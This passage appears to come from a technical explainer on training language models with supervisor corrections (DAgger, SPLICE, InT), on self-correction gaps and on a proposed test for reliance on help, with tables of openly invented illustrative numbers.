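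Ortega and colleagues' solution is to let the learner act, keep its action in the record, and then train it on what the expert would have done at that point. The learner's own action serves only as context for later steps. DAgger is similar, although its purpose is to deal with unfamiliar situations. Because the expert knows something the learner can't see, copying demonstrations more accurately can't remove the advantage of corrections.

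A model can also learn that a correction follows a mistake. In a training conversation, for example, the model might write 17 × 4 = 58, a supervisor might reply that it should be 68, and the model might thank the supervisor and continue. If developers train on all of the model's lines, it learns to make the mistake, wait for the correction and agree. This can happen even if the model is never rewarded for being corrected.

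The training designs differ in how likely they are to cause these two problems. The answers below follow from what each design puts in the text, and are not experimental results:

| Training design | Could the model learn to wait for help? | Could it trust its own ideas as if they were the supervisor's? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that include errors and the supervisor's replies | Yes | Less likely, because the replies have a different label |
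| SPLICE | Unlikely, because the failed text is gone | Yes, because the student also trains on text that follows the tutor's ideas |
| InT | Unlikely, because the error is gone | Less likely, because training stops at the end of the correction |
| DAgger, while the learner is acting | Unlikely, because the model learns to take the right step itself | Unlikely, because the expert's actions aren't part of the context |

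InT's later reinforcement learning also lets the model find out where its own ideas lead. SPLICE has no such stage.

### Do models notice errors in their own text?

A model that corrects errors in a user's message may miss the same errors in its own text. Tsui traces much of this gap to training data. In several common datasets for training models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 to 170 of them.

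When Tsui fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on traces from reasoning models, it showed a smaller gap between correcting its own errors and correcting a user's. The gap narrowed even for mathematical errors, although over 98% of the traces weren't about mathematics. On a set of grade-school problems, the fine-tuned model reached the right answer 36% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 56% when it was in a user's message. Models trained to reason had little or no gap, so this may be less of a problem in newer systems.

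In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label on a message affects how a model treats an error. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim as a user's message, a tool's result or a stored memory.

With the best label, the model's rate of explicitly rejecting the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 experiments. For Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics, it rose from 0% to 87%. Repeating the claim may also have drawn attention to it. In another test with one model, part of the improvement came from marking the claim off from the surrounding text, and the rest came from the label. Each experiment had only 30 cases.

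The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so the new labels made errors more visible but did not make final answers more accurate. Counting only explicit corrections therefore underestimates how many errors a model can fix.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also found that detecting and correcting errors are separate abilities. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected 26.8%. A version of Claude detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The most accurate model in the study corrected the smallest share of its errors, perhaps because the few it made were the hardest. A fair comparison should therefore also give every model the same set of errors to correct.

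### A test for reliance

A researcher could test for reliance on corrections by comparing three copies of a model: one without further training, one trained on corrections, and one trained for equally long without corrections. Each copy would attempt familiar and new types of problem, both with a supervisor and alone. For example, the familiar problems could be two-digit multiplications and the new ones word problems that require the same skill. The third copy is necessary because extra practice can improve a model even if the corrections teach it nothing.

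The researcher would also check each step of the unaided attempts and count how many contain an error, how many errors the model notices and how many it repairs. These invented numbers show how reliance and real learning might differ:

| Out of 100 problems | Before training | Trained, relies on help | Trained, has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar type, solved with help | 50 | 85 | 85 |
| Familiar type, solved alone | 30 | 35 | 70 |
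| New type, solved with help | 45 | 75 | 75 |
| New type, solved alone | 25 | 22 | 50 |
| New type alone: attempts with an error | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| New type alone: errors noticed | 15 | 8 | 30 |
| New type alone: errors repaired | 5 | 2 | 15 |

The two trained models perform equally well with a supervisor's help. Without that help, the reliant model solves 50 fewer familiar problems, while the other solves 15 fewer. On new problems, the reliant model does no better than before training and fixes hardly any of its errors.

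The drop in performance when corrections stop is not enough to identify reliance, because a model could learn to use help better without losing any ability to work alone. The unaided scores therefore matter too. The error counts show whether the model has learned to avoid errors, repair them, or both.

Reliably distinguishing a 25% success rate from a 35% one takes about 330 different problems for each model, so 100 is too few.

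Yang and colleagues and Mahdavi and colleagues have done part of this test for InT and SPLICE:

| Test | InT | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|
| New problems, without help | Passed, with a small gain over reinforcement learning alone | Passed, with a small gain over training on the demonstrator's own traces |
| Subjects other than mathematics | Not reported | Not reported |
| The trained model with and without help | Not reported | Not reported |
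| Errors made, noticed and repaired | Two example traces, no counts | No counts, though the researchers counted passages that resemble hints |

Both methods pass the most important test, since their models improve on new problems without a supervisor. The results don't show whether the models would have done much better with help, or whether they improved by making fewer errors or by repairing more. Researchers could find out by rerunning the existing models with and without a supervisor and grading each step.
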